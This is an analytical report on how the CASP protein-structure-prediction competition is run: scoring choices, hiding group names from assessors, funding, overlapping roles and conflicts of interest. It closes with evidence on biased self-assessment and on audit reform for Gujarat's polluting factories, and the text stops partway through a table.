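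Fixed classes don't remove the need for judgment. *Prediction of homoprotein and heteroprotein complexes by protein docking and template‐based modeling* (2016) gives CAPRI's ranking for 25 targets it shared with CASP in 2014. The Seok group had acceptable or better models for 15 targets, 14 of which reached at least medium quality. The Huang group succeeded on 16 but reached medium quality on only 13. CAPRI ranked Seok first because it had decided that quality mattered more than the number of successes, though a biologist who just wants a usable model might prefer the reverse.

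### Would a fixed formula be better?

CASP could avoid many of these arguments by publishing a formula before each season and sticking to it. Predictors would know how they would be scored, and low-ranked groups could not blame the assessor's taste. A fixed formula would also stop assessors from trying several rules and keeping the one they like. Yuan and colleagues tried floors of both −2 and 0 and preferred −2 because it separated the groups better. They chose their nine measures after studying how the scores were related. Masking should keep such choices from favoring a particular group, but a rule chosen because it separates the groups well may also exaggerate the importance of small differences.

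However, a fixed formula can't cover problems its writers didn't foresee. One written before the 2006 season would probably not have included Read's test. In 2024 CASP released an RNA target with a chemical error in the small molecule bound to it, and the assessors had to drop the target from that part of the analysis.

The organizers' plans can also go wrong. In one phase of the 2024 round, they gave predictors thousands of ready-made models per protein to see who could make the best use of them. A formula would simply have ranked the teams, but Yuan and colleagues warned that the winners had probably also kept generating their own models with AlphaFold3, so the phase may not have tested how well they used the ones supplied.

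Publishing the formula early would also encourage predictors to tune their programs to it, although this already happens to some extent. *PARSEbp* (2026), a program that tries to pick out the best RNA models, uses the 2024 assessors' weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 as one definition of a correct answer and INF as another. Later assessors may therefore have to judge software shaped by those weights.

The arguments for discretion are much stronger for the analysis than for the ranking. For single proteins, most reasonable ranking formulas produce the same winners, so CASP would lose little by fixing one in advance. Assessors would still be free to drop bad targets, inspect models and explain why a method failed. For RNA, Miao and Westhof similarly ask for more explicit rules, including separate comparisons for human and automatic predictions, but count manual inspection among the present system's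 strengths. Where the measures produce substantially different rankings, as they do for RNA, CASP could publish a ranking for each and let readers choose the one that fits their purpose.

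## What is hidden from the assessors and what is published afterwards

While assessors are choosing weights and dropping targets, they should not know whose models they are judging. CASP gives each group a number, which the assessors see instead of a name. In slides for the 2024 conference, Kryshtafovych shows a file called R1252TS167_3o.pdb. R1252 is the target, a complex of several RNA chains, 167 is the group's number, and 3 marks the third of its models. An assessor can compare the model with the experimental structure but has no direct way to tell who group 167 is.

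### From upload to the conference

The table shows who knows what as such a model passes through a round.

| Stage | The predictor | The Prediction Center | The assessor | Other predictors and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Has the sequence but not the answer | Knows the group's name and may have the answer | Does not know the name | Can see which servers have submitted |
| After the servers' deadline | Same | Same | Same | Can see the servers' models |
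| Judging | Has no official score yet | Has names, answers and scores | Has answers and scores, with numbers for names | Can read the methods abstracts from late October |
| After the assessors' meeting | May get an invitation to speak | Same | Learns the names | Same |
| Just before the conference | Learns the score and rank | Same | Same | Can see models, scores and names |

The Center has to know who sent each model, because it manages the registrations and helps groups that run into trouble. In 2024 one predictor could not upload a model of a very large complex and emailed it to Kryshtafovych. Kryshtafovych asked what software had made "that yarn ball", and the predictor said it was AlphaFold. The slides show the exchange with the predictor's name blanked out.

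CASP bans groups from contacting assessors with queries. This prevents emails that could reveal both a group and its method, and it stops groups from arguing for their own models before the ranking is final. However, CASP's description of the 2026 round mentions no penalty for breaking the ban. Because the ban is about queries, it also does not clearly cover assessors and predictors who meet for other reasons, as they often must in a small field.

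Predictors see each other's models at different times. According to the review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, servers have to submit without seeing anyone else's work, while expert groups can study the servers' results before their own deadline. In 2020 the Protein Structure Prediction Center promised to publish the servers' models shortly after each target's prediction window closed. In June 2026 CASP was updating an open online folder of predictions while the season was still running. Moult and colleagues report that expert groups in 2006 usually started from a server's model, so a high score for an expert group may partly reflect somebody else's server.

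The public can also track server submissions during the season. CASP's *Summary of prediction receiving status for servers at Prediction Center* lists the servers by name and shows how many models each has submitted for a target. The page contains no scores, and CASP updates it every 30 minutes.

CAPRI, which shares targets with CASP, runs a contest in which groups try to pick the best of other people's models. Predictors may submit up to 100 models per target for this. According to *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes*, which covers the 2022 joint experiment, CAPRI shuffled the models before giving them to the groups.

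Assessors view the results through a password-protected part of CASP's system, where, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the evaluations are anonymized. In 2006, assessors learned the groups' names only after presenting their results at the post-season meeting, "to avoid ranking bias". The organizers' report on the 2002 round also describes a full ranking being completed before the names were revealed. An assessor who had already presented a ranking to colleagues would find it awkward to change it in favor of a friend's group.

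The order was probably the same in 2024. Kryshtafovych's timeline has a period of "blind" assessment, then an assessors' meeting with "open cards for assessors", and then the conference, where the public gets the results. The timeline doesn't show whether the assessors saw the names before or after giving their presentations. For 2026, CASP promises independent assessors and repeats the ban on contacting them, but its description of the round doesn't mention masking. CASP has masked names for so long that it very likely still does, though it could confirm this in a sentence.

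### How an assessor might guess

Each group keeps the same number for the whole round. Assessors need this to add up the group's scores, but it also means that an assessor who recognizes one of the group's models can identify the rest.

A model's format can hint at which group made it. In 2022, CASP asked predictors to state how confident they were about the position of each atom. Most gave one value for a whole amino acid. Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) report in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* that only four groups gave separate values for the atoms: Bench, Yang, Yang-Server and Yang-Multimer. They mention this because it slightly affected one of the tests, and nothing in the paper suggests that the assessors used it to identify anyone. But an assessor who knew which groups did this could have narrowed the possible sources of such a model from 132 groups to four.

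An assessor could also try to identify who made an entry by running the target's sequence through a public prediction server and looking for a similar model among the entries. Several such servers are open to everyone, and CASP itself recommends ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold2, to biologists who need a structure. This would work less well now than it once did, because so many groups build on AlphaFold that a model resembling its output could come from dozens of them. Yuan and colleagues found that, of the groups in the 2024 single-protein category that described their methods, most used AlphaFold2 and nearly half used AlphaFold3.

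The methods abstracts could also help assessors identify groups. CASP planned to publish them in late October 2026, when judging was also due to end. In 2024 it published them in a document arranged by group name. If assessors read the abstracts before their meeting, they could try to match unusual models to unusual methods. CASP could avoid this by holding the abstracts back until after the meeting.

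CASP masks the names from the outside assessors, but not necessarily from everyone who contributes to an assessment. Kryshtafovych, a co-author of the 2024 protein and RNA assessments, works at the Center, which has the names. The author lists do not show what Kryshtafovych did for each paper, and the work may have been limited to data and software.

Masking fails most obviously when one group is far ahead. AlphaFold2 entered the 2020 round as group 427. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020), the other teams' best performances on moderately difficult proteins typically scored about 75 out of 100, while group 427 scored around 90. Andrei Lupas of the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, who judged the most accurate models that year, said that he and most other people had guessed the group was AlphaFold.

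The guess can hardly have affected who came first, since group 427 would have won under any sensible formula, but it could have influenced how an assessor interpreted the group's errors. John Moult said it was sometimes unclear whether a mismatch was AlphaFold's mistake or came from the experiment. An assessor who knows that a model comes from a famous laboratory may be quicker to blame the experiment.

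When groups have similar scores, assessors will find it harder to guess which group is which, but a small favor to one group could also change the ranking more. In 2024 no single group stood out for proteins, so hiding names was probably both more effective and more useful in that category than in 2020. Nobody seems to have measured how often assessors guess correctly. CASP could easily do so by asking them to write down their guesses before they learn the names.

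### Several entries from one laboratory

The 200 groups in the 2024 round came from 110 laboratories. Much of the difference is harmless, because CASP lets the same people enter one expert group and one server without special permission. Some laboratories appear to enter more than that. CASP's *3D structure evaluation*, a results page for 2024, lists four groups whose names begin with CSSB, and the list of servers for 2026 has four whose names begin with DASLAB.

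Extra entries give a laboratory more chances to win. Suppose 20 laboratories are equally good and enter one group each, so each has a 5 percent chance of coming first. If one of them enters four groups instead, there are 23 entries, and its chance rises to 4 in 23, or about 17 percent. This assumes the four groups perform independently of each other. Four near-copies would add much less to its chances, but they could still fill the top of the table. They would also change everyone's z-scores by shifting the average.

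Under its 2026 rules, CASP cancels any extra group that it has not approved in advance. An acceptable reason for an extra group would be to test two conceptually different methods, such as one based on templates and one based on AI. The assessors and organizers later check again that the difference between the groups is valid.

Masking makes the later check difficult. An assessor can notice that two numbered groups keep submitting nearly identical models, but needs the names to know whether the groups come from the same laboratory. The organizers can check this at any time, but the assessors presumably have to wait until they get the names, after they have presented their rankings.

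It's also hard to say what counts as a valid difference when so many methods share a core. CASP evidently accepted the Yang lab's three winning groups in 2024 as separate entries, since Yuan and colleagues rank all three. That makes sense for comparing methods, but a count of the laboratories that have reached the top level should include the Yang lab only once.

### Groups that prefer to stay anonymous

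Masking keeps names from the assessors for a few months. Some groups, such as newcomers or companies that fear an embarrassing result, might want their names never to be made public. In 2018 CASP let groups apply to enter anonymously, to attract newcomers and encourage people to try new methods.

An anonymous group had to write a full abstract, which CASP would not normally release, and a second one for publication, which summarized the approach without details that could identify the group. The same people could register both an anonymous group and a regular one, within the limits on multiple entries.

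CASP limited anonymity in two ways. It would name the top performers in each category even if they had registered anonymously. And if an anonymous group published its CASP results independently, the organizers would take this as permission to reveal its name, so that readers could check the claim against the official scores. Otherwise, CASP promised to do its best to keep groups anonymous but did not guarantee it.

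A company could therefore hide a bad result, but it could not win in secret or advertise a result that nobody could check. This is reasonable for a competition that wants as many entrants as possible, but it biases the public record, because someone who looks up a company will find its successes and may miss its failures. A company could also enter one method openly and a riskier one anonymously, then talk only about the first. CASP did not define "top performers", so a group could not know in advance how well it could do and still stay anonymous. The description of the 2026 round does not mention anonymous entry, so the policy may have lapsed.

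### What comes out before the conference

In 2020, according to the Oxford research blog Blopig, CASP released the results only a few hours before the conference began. People started discussing them on Twitter almost immediately, and a chart showing group 427 far above everyone else soon circulated. The public therefore saw who had won before the assessors had explained why, or whether the difference mattered.

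In November, before groups know their ranks, CASP invites those with the most accurate models, and those with the most interesting methods, to give talks. An invited group can therefore guess that it did well or at least did something interesting.

Early publication also allows competitors to pick the figures they like. Mao and Yang report that the Nankai and Tianjin team came first for complexes of protein with RNA or DNA in 2026, but that ranking covered only servers and used a score that combined two stages. The report states both qualifications, but its headline about "multiple first places" omits them. *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* gives more context for the KiharaLab team's 2024 result on complexes. It lists first and second place for the model the team had ranked highest, depending on how heavily the formula penalizes failures, and fourth and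 sixth place when all five of the team's models count. Readers can check all four ranks on CASP's website.

The threat to deny recognition to groups without a methods abstract seems to have limited effect. In the single-protein category in 2024, 161 groups submitted predictions, but Yuan and colleagues had abstracts for only 69. Some laboratories may have covered several groups in one abstract, so the real gap could be smaller. Even so, the assessors could say little about the methods many competitors had used. This is a serious loss, because the assessors are supposed to explain which methods work as well as rank the groups. Yuan and colleagues could still show from the 69 abstracts that groups using AlphaFold3 did better than those using only AlphaFold2.

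The abstracts also give predictors some influence over who presents at the conference, though this does not affect how their predictions are scored. In 2020 CASP planned to have predictors discuss and score each other's abstracts, and to take this into account when choosing some of the talks. In 2026 it asked participants to nominate abstracts for a session on methods.

### The special issue

The full analysis appears in a special issue of a scientific journal, which in recent rounds has been *Proteins*. In the issue on the 2006 round, the assessors' papers on the main structure categories came before five papers by some of the more successful teams. Moult and colleagues called the assessors' papers "probably the most important in the whole issue". They urged predictors to write about what had gone wrong as well as what had gone right, and to explain why if they could. The journal sent both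 the assessors' and the teams' papers to peer review.

Predictors still contribute by invitation. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (2025) brings together five groups from the category for estimating the accuracy of models, chosen partly for their performance and partly to show different approaches. In such papers, predictors can explain their methods in more detail than an assessor could, but they are describing their own work, and readers hear much less from groups that did badly.

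Peer review seems to have been lighter for the organizers. The journal received and accepted their overview of the 2024 round on the same day, 7 October 2025, according to the dates printed on Kryshtafovych and colleagues' paper. Reviewers may have seen an earlier version, but an ordinary review could not have taken place after submission. Since the overview relies heavily on the assessors' papers, lighter review would matter less for the scores than for the organizers' own opinions about where the field is heading.

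The paper by Yuan and colleagues came out in August 2025, eight months after the conference. Until then, people who had not attended had the scores but not the assessors' full explanation of them.

### Whether a competitor can delay or veto an assessment

None of CASP's published rules gives a competitor the right to approve, edit, delay or veto an assessment. CASP announces in advance when it will release the results, and the schedule has no step at which competitors review them. The anonymity policy also limits competitors' control, because it lets CASP name a successful group against its wishes.

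Rules alone can't prove that nobody has applied pressure in private. A competitor who reviewed an assessor's paper for the journal could also ask for changes or reply slowly. But the scores would have been public for months by then, so a hostile reviewer could at most delay the assessor's interpretation of them.

Predictors control some of what they contribute. In 2020 CASP posted recordings of talks only if the speakers agreed. A group can also write a vague abstract, or none, and leave the assessors with a score they cannot explain. Competitors' greatest power is that they can choose not to enter.

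Laboratories that supply targets can keep their experimental data confidential even after the assessment, according to CASP's 2026 call for targets. This probably helps attract drug companies, but it could leave readers with a score and no structure to check it against. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* includes a declaration that the funders had no role in the analysis or in the decision to publish.

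### What other people do with the data

Those who reanalyze CASP's results tend to develop prediction methods themselves, so they have the skills for it but also a stake in the outcome. *Predicting residue‐specific qualities of individual protein models using residual neural networks* reanalyzes the 2020 contest in estimating accuracy. It ranks 31 groups by the official formula, with the programs MASS2 and LAW first and second. It then changes how the formula measures the detection of badly modeled regions and adds a measure that the official evaluation did not use. MASS2 stays first and LAW drops to third. The paper is about methods for the same task, so it is hardly a neutral audit, but MASS2's first place does not depend on the official choice of measure.

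*StoPred* uses the data to test a new program that predicts how many copies of each protein a complex contains. It compares the program's answers for 28 complexes from the 2024 round with those of the expert groups. The assessors had no part in this comparison, and CASP did not have to approve it. But later programs face an easier test than the CASP entries did, because the CASP groups answered before the structures were public, while later developers can look up the answers. Even developers who keep these structures out of the training data may be tempted to choose the version of their program that happens to do best on them.

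Competitors also use the data to study their own failures. The LCBio group entered the 2024 RNA contest and examined its own models in *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, using the official scores from CASP's download area without recalculating them. It compared the models at successive levels of structure and found that the local helices were reliable but the assembly of several molecules was still speculative.

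Readers who distrust an assessor's formula can sometimes rerun the ranking themselves. Simpkin and colleagues put their code for the 2022 single-protein ranking online, which they adapted from a program Joana Pereira wrote for the 2020 round. With the code and the public scores, a critic can change a weight and see how the groups' ranks change.

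## Money and people that cross the lines between the roles

Such checks rely on public scores and models hosted on a website. Since 2012, most of the money for the website has come from one grant from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Krzysztof Fidelis leads the project.

NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021), the public record of that year's renewal, lists an award of $638,990. NIH paid the same amount in 2023 and 2024. NIH's *Prospective analysis to determine model accuracy performance and boundaries* (2022) lists an additional supplement of $297,890.

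The two regular awards for 2023 and 2024 come to about $1.28 million, or roughly $10 for each of the 128,000 submissions in the 2024 round. CASP costs this little because others pay for much of the work. Laboratories solve the target structures with their own money, and assessors may have their own grants. For example, *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16*, by Mulvaney, Kryshtafovych and Topf, lists CASP's grant as support for Kryshtafovych only. The German Research Foundation and the Wellcome Trust supported the other two.

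The grant that pays for the Prediction Center's work also has some bearing on what CASP tests. In the application, the organizers promised to shift their emphasis from small proteins to large ones and complexes, and NIH funded that plan.

### The grant runs out

The grant period ended on 31 May 2025. On 2 July, Science reported that the money had run out and that both of the Center's staff members had received layoff notices. Without them, CASP would have had nobody to keep the unpublished structures secure or receive the models. On 21 July, STAT reported that Google DeepMind, a past winner, would make a one-time gift to cover about twelve months, which would cost about $640,000 at the old rate.

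It is unclear who paid for the whole of the 2026 round. Twelve months of funding from July 2025 would have run out around July 2026, before CASP had finished releasing targets or begun the main period of judging. NIH may have renewed the grant, another donor may have helped, or the Center may have made the gift last longer. CASP still credits NIGMS as its sponsor in the footer of its web pages, but it displays the logos of the 2026 round's funders without sums or dates.

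A competitor that pays for a test, as some AI developers have also done, could gain influence without asking for it. The organizers might hesitate to add a category in which the donor does badly, or might soften their account of its failures in the hope of another gift. CASP's description of the 2026 round contains no rule about gifts from competitors. A one-time gift creates less pressure than yearly payments would, because the donor has no next installment to withhold, but an organization that recently came close to closing will still be thinking about next year's funding.

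There is no sign that the gift changed any result. For 2026, the organizers chose categories where deep learning still does badly, which a company promoting AlphaFold's success is unlikely to have asked for. They submitted their overview of the 2024 round in October 2025, after the reported gift. In it, Kryshtafovych and colleagues openly reported that AlphaFold3 did slightly worse than the best competitor on single proteins and protein complexes, and worse than the best group on RNA.

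Arne Elofsson, an outside scientist, had supplied results from the AlphaFold3 server. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credited it with beating every group that took part at placing small molecules on proteins, but added that only about half of those results were accurate enough for a chemist choosing the next compound to make. They also warned that the test was fairly easy because related structures were already public.

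They could have been more open about the money, though. They named the NIH grant as their only funding and declared no conflicts of interest. That may well be accurate, since the grant covered the period of the 2024 round. But much of the overview compares AlphaFold with its rivals, and mentioning the gift would have let readers take it into account.

CASP may not be able to count on DeepMind as a donor. Scientific American reports that the company has broken up the AlphaFold team. If DeepMind loses interest in the field, it will have less reason to influence CASP or to rescue it again.

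### Who has held more than one role

The roles overlap through people as well as money. The table lists people who have held two or more roles, or who have close working ties to someone in another role. The list is incomplete, and no source documents a distorted result from any of these cases.

| Person | Roles and ties |
|---|---|
| Andriy Kryshtafovych | Organizer; works at the Prediction Center; co-author of the 2024 assessments of single proteins, complexes, RNA and small molecules bound to proteins |
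| Torsten Schwede | Assessor in 2006 and 2010; organizer by 2016; co-author of the 2022 assessment of accuracy estimates |
| John Moult | Organizer since 1994; co-author of the 2022 assessment of ensembles |
| Maya Topf | Organizer; co-author of the 2024 analysis of electron microscope data |
| Anna Tramontano | Assessor in 2000 and 2002; organizer by 2004 |
| Nick Grishin | Adviser and assessor in 2024; adviser in 2026 |
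| David Baker and John Jumper | Leading predictors; advisers in 2026 |
| Janani Durairaj | Works at Schwede's university; co-author of the 2024 assessment of small molecules and assessor of the same category in 2026 |
| Alisia Fadini | Assessor of accuracy estimates in 2024; co-author of a later paper with competitors in that category |
| Marc Lensink | First author of the CASP–CAPRI assessment of complexes in 2014; co-author of a paper on the MassiveFold models that competitors received in 2024 |

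The moves by Tramontano and Schwede are the easiest to defend. Each had judged before becoming an organizer, so neither had to hold both jobs at once. A former assessor also knows what assessors need, but might appoint successors who judge in the same way. CASP has no rule against this, though assessors can add their own measures.

### Organizers who help to judge

Schwede's co-authorship in 2022 is different because he was an organizer by then. Kryshtafovych's work on the 2024 assessments is also different, because it went beyond supplying data and software. Yuan and colleagues' contribution statement credits him with helping to conceive and carry out the study of single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, also lists supervision among his contributions. Both papers declare no conflicts of interest. Such declarations are usually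 about money, so a reader has to check CASP's website to learn that Kryshtafovych is an organizer and another author, Grishin, is an adviser.

An organizer in this position can influence which questions CASP asks, how the Center computes the scores and how the paper explains them. CASP once barred assessors from direct involvement in organizing, but had dropped that rule by 2018.

Organizers have an interest in how the whole round turns out, because they have to persuade a funder that CASP is worth paying for. This may be a bigger risk than favoritism toward a particular group. In their NIH application, they pointed to "dramatic improvements in model accuracy" in recent rounds. Results that show progress make the next application easier to write, though results that show important unsolved problems can help too.

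The 2024 papers don't seem to overstate the progress. Yuan and colleagues found minimal improvement for single proteins. The assessors of complexes thought some of the apparent gain might reflect easier targets, and the organizers repeated this caveat in their overview. They concluded that "things seem to have stalled".

No organizer co-wrote the 2024 papers on accuracy estimates and on the RNA-Puzzles evaluation, so CASP can evidently get an assessment written without one, at least when the outside team has enough experience. For the other categories, CASP could keep the Center's technical help but leave supervision and interpretation to outsiders.

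Organizers also helped develop some of the scores. Moult and Fidelis co-wrote the 2001 paper that Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite for GDT_TS. Schwede co-wrote the 2017 paper on QS-score, which measures how many contacts between the chains of a complex a model gets right. CASP used QS-score in 2024 to test accuracy estimates. The inventor of a score may be slow to notice its faults, but both methods are published, and critics can compare the results with those from other scores.

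### The Basel connection

The category for small molecules bound to proteins, which matter to drug companies, shows how one circle of researchers can become important to a whole part of CASP. Durairaj, Jérôme Eberhardt and Peter Škrinjar co-wrote the 2024 assessment. They also wrote a 2025 preprint with Schwede on whether the new programs can really predict how a molecule binds or have mostly memorized known examples. In 2026 CASP made Durairaj the category's assessor.

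The organizers' overview also cited the preprint's result to explain why the good scores of 2024 might not carry over to new drugs. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the preprint showed that the programs did dramatically worse on complexes unlike any in their training data.

That warning is sensible, and a group that has studied memorization is well placed to design a test for it. But an organizer and an assessor who work on the same question may overlook the same problems. If they define a "novel" complex too strictly or too loosely, nobody else in the category has the same authority to say so. CASP's rules do not cover such ties. A second assessment team from elsewhere, as CASP has for RNA, would be a better safeguard than removing someone who knows the subject.

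### Advisers who compete

CASP's scientific advisory board has seven members in 2026. Two of them, Baker and Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind. Baker's laboratory develops the RoseTTAFold programs, and Jumper led the work on AlphaFold2 at DeepMind.

Since the organizers have consulted the board about categories, an adviser could argue for a category that suits their own program, or hear about a new one early and start preparing. Early notice may be the more useful advantage, because the organizers can discount an obviously self-serving argument. CASP's published rules for 2026 don't specify whether advisers must stay out of discussions that affect their own entries, or what advisers learn before everyone else.

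But advisers do not judge the models, and nothing in CASP's description of the board suggests that they see unpublished structures. Knowing about a new category in advance helps a competitor far less than knowing an answer. CASP could remove most of the concern by publishing its plans for new categories as soon as it discusses them with the board.

CASP recommends ColabFold, which is based on AlphaFold2, and the RoseTTAFold server to biologists, so each recommendation benefits a CASP adviser's program. CASP explains that the tools did well in its tests. That is a good reason to recommend them, but it would be better to mention the advisers' connection to them too.

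### Do organizers compete, and do assessors supply targets?

CASP bans assessors from competing, but its description of the 2026 round has no matching ban for organizers or their laboratories. The gap is surprising because organizers have more to exploit. They know which targets are coming, and an organizer who competed could make the targets that suited their own automatic program server-only.

The most successful methods in the organizers' overview of 2024 came from laboratories other than their own. They include the Yang lab's server for proteins, Vfold for RNA, and the ClusPro team's combination of older physics-based methods with AlphaFold for immune complexes. The organizers therefore weren't writing about their own victories, though an organizer's laboratory may still have taken part. CASP could rule this out by explicitly extending the ban to organizers.

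CASP accepts offers of targets from anyone who has solved a suitable structure, and its 2026 rules do not exclude assessors. Supplying a target would give an assessor no special access to the answer, since assessors see the answers anyway. But if the models did not match the experimental result, the assessor would have to decide whether their own measurement was good enough to keep, and might be reluctant to cancel the target.

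It is hard to tell how often this happens. *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers* lists the RNA assessors Rhiju Das and Rachael Kretsch as authors, along with Moult, Kryshtafovych and researchers from the laboratories that solved the structures. The author list alone does not show that either assessor supplied a target. Another author, Marcus Hartmann, helped assess the most accurate protein models in 2020, so at least some people move between judging and working with the laboratories that provide targets.

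Lensink helped to produce the MassiveFold models and also judged complexes, so the overlap between the two roles concerns models rather than targets. Lensink might be inclined to think well of entries built on the MassiveFold models. But every group received those models, and the organizers reported that the models generally did not improve the best results, although they helped some weaker groups.

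Fadini assessed accuracy estimates and then wrote a first draft of *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* with several of the competitors. An assessor who expects to write with the winners has a small reason to care who wins. If assessors finish the ranking first, with the names hidden, the collaboration can't affect it, and readers learn more about why the methods worked.

### Why tolerate any of this?

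CASP's organizers have defended independent judging more fully than the exceptions to it. The best argument for the exceptions is that few people are qualified to judge. An RNA assessor has to know how experiments on RNA go wrong, how the prediction programs work and which mistakes matter to a biologist. Anyone with that knowledge has probably developed a method, solved a structure or worked with an organizer.

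If CASP refused to appoint anyone who had written a paper with an organizer, it would lose many of its experienced judges, because Kryshtafovych, an organizer, co-writes so many assessments. The rule would exclude even former assessors whose only tie to the organizers was having judged a previous round, so it would do little to prevent favoritism.

CASP's subject also offers some protection against bias, because a predicted protein structure can be compared with a measured one. A biased assessor can change the weights or drop a target, but cannot change the measured structure. In *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, John Moult tells Chen that clear results showed some of the field's enthusiasms to be "duds", which researchers would otherwise have pursued for years. People who helped run the test shared those enthusiasms, but that did not prevent the negative results.

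This protection is weaker where the answer is less certain. For ensembles, a model that matches none of the measured shapes might be wrong, or it might show a real shape that the experiment missed. The 2022 assessment of ensembles, the first in that category, had Kryshtafovych as its first author and Moult as its last. It was a pilot, and CASP may have had trouble finding anyone else to do the assessment, but outside judgment is most valuable when the measurements leave room for opinion.

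CASP pays no prize money, but as Chen points out, AlphaFold's scores brought its makers enormous prestige and later a Nobel Prize. Moult says he wanted to assess science "not to be a policeman, but to try and advance the field", and that aim suits an arrangement in which colleagues often swap roles. But CASP can't rely on goodwill alone when success can bring such large rewards.

Newer contests can separate these roles less than CASP does. Chen describes the Virtual Cell Challenge, which the Arc Institute launched in 2025 to test predictions of how cells respond when researchers silence a gene. Arc produced the data, kept the results for 100 genes secret and planned to use them to rank the entries itself. Having one institute do all of this saves money and time, but entrants have to trust Arc at every stage.

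The other main defense of overlapping roles is that open data would expose a biased judge, because critics can rerun the ranking. But critics may still need the assessor's cooperation. Yuan and colleagues, for example, offer their processed data and code only on request.

Outsiders can also use open data to detect a bad score much more easily than a bad choice of questions. The data doesn't show which targets the organizers turned down, which categories an adviser talked them out of, or what they decided not to test because a donor might object. To check for this, outsiders would need records of the decisions as well as the results. CASP could publish its reasons for adding or dropping a category, the advisers' interests and the terms of any gift without revealing any structures.

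## What happens when the party being tested chooses, pays or grades the tester

CASP's rules stop competitors from grading their own entries, so we have to look elsewhere to see what happens when they can. Researchers have measured the effect in scientific software and pollution audits. The evidence in AI is more limited, and most of it concerns what might have gone wrong.

### Developers who grade their own methods

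Scientists who develop software often have to grade it themselves. Some journals and referees require anyone publishing a new method to compare it with existing ones. The developer then chooses the data, the measures of success and the settings for the rival programs. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods. The researchers' own method came first in "an unreasonable majority of cases", and none of the papers reported that it was good but not the best.

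Norel and colleagues blame much of this on selective reporting. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two measures. When authors used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them.

The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks on programs that match short fragments of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and one called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best, which makes sense because the speakers had no reason to favor it.

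The survey alone does not prove bias. New programs may be better than old ones, and a developer whose program loses may never publish the comparison. Stolovitzky also helped develop the DREAM challenges, in which developers submit their work to a fixed assessment, and so had an interest in showing that such contests were needed.

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, found a way to distinguish bias in favor of new methods from real progress. They studied methods for cleaning up data from a laboratory chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. When a paper introduced a new method and compared it with an older one, they searched for later comparisons of the same two methods by people who had developed neither.

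In the papers that introduced them, the new methods beat the old in 18 of 19 pairs, or 94.7 percent. In later papers, the same methods won only 64.3 percent of 77 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. A rate of 50 percent would have meant no progress, so the new methods were better on average, but much less reliably than their developers had reported.

The sample is small, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were by the new methods' developers. Buchka and colleagues could not calculate a margin of error. They found a gap in the same direction when they counted each analysis within a paper separately, with new methods winning 83.2 percent of the developers' analyses and 61.2 percent of other people's.

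Developers can create such a gap without cheating. If their own program gives a bad result, they will look for a bug, but will probably accept a bad result from a rival program. They may also try several versions of their method and report the best one, which tends to do worse on new data because part of its lead was luck.

Buchka and colleagues want journals to accept papers about methods that are good but not the best, and to publish more comparisons by neutral researchers, which some journals had begun to encourage. But they doubt that even honest authors can remove the bias entirely, because people always know their own method better than anyone else's.

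### Polluters who hire their own auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the air, and reports to the factory and the state pollution board. The written rules included safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

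*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the factories, the auditors and the board all considered the audits unreliable. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

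Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board in 2009 and 2010 to test a different system in an experiment covering 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants under the new system. Each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. They came unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor.

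In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to their accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000 rupees.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of those plants near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors or use the results to set anyone's pay.

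The old system was as bad as people had said. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants kept particles in their boiler smoke within the legal limit, with 73 percent just under it, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. The engineers found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but for boiler smoke, 39 percent of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

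The audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system, so the reform had not merely attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, but some of it remains when the researchers cap the highest readings.

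The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

### Which change made the difference?

Every plant under the new system got all the changes, so these results show only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, but they have some weaker evidence on individual changes.

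| Change | Began in | Evidence that it worked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Year 1 | None |
| Payment from a central pool | Year 1 | None |
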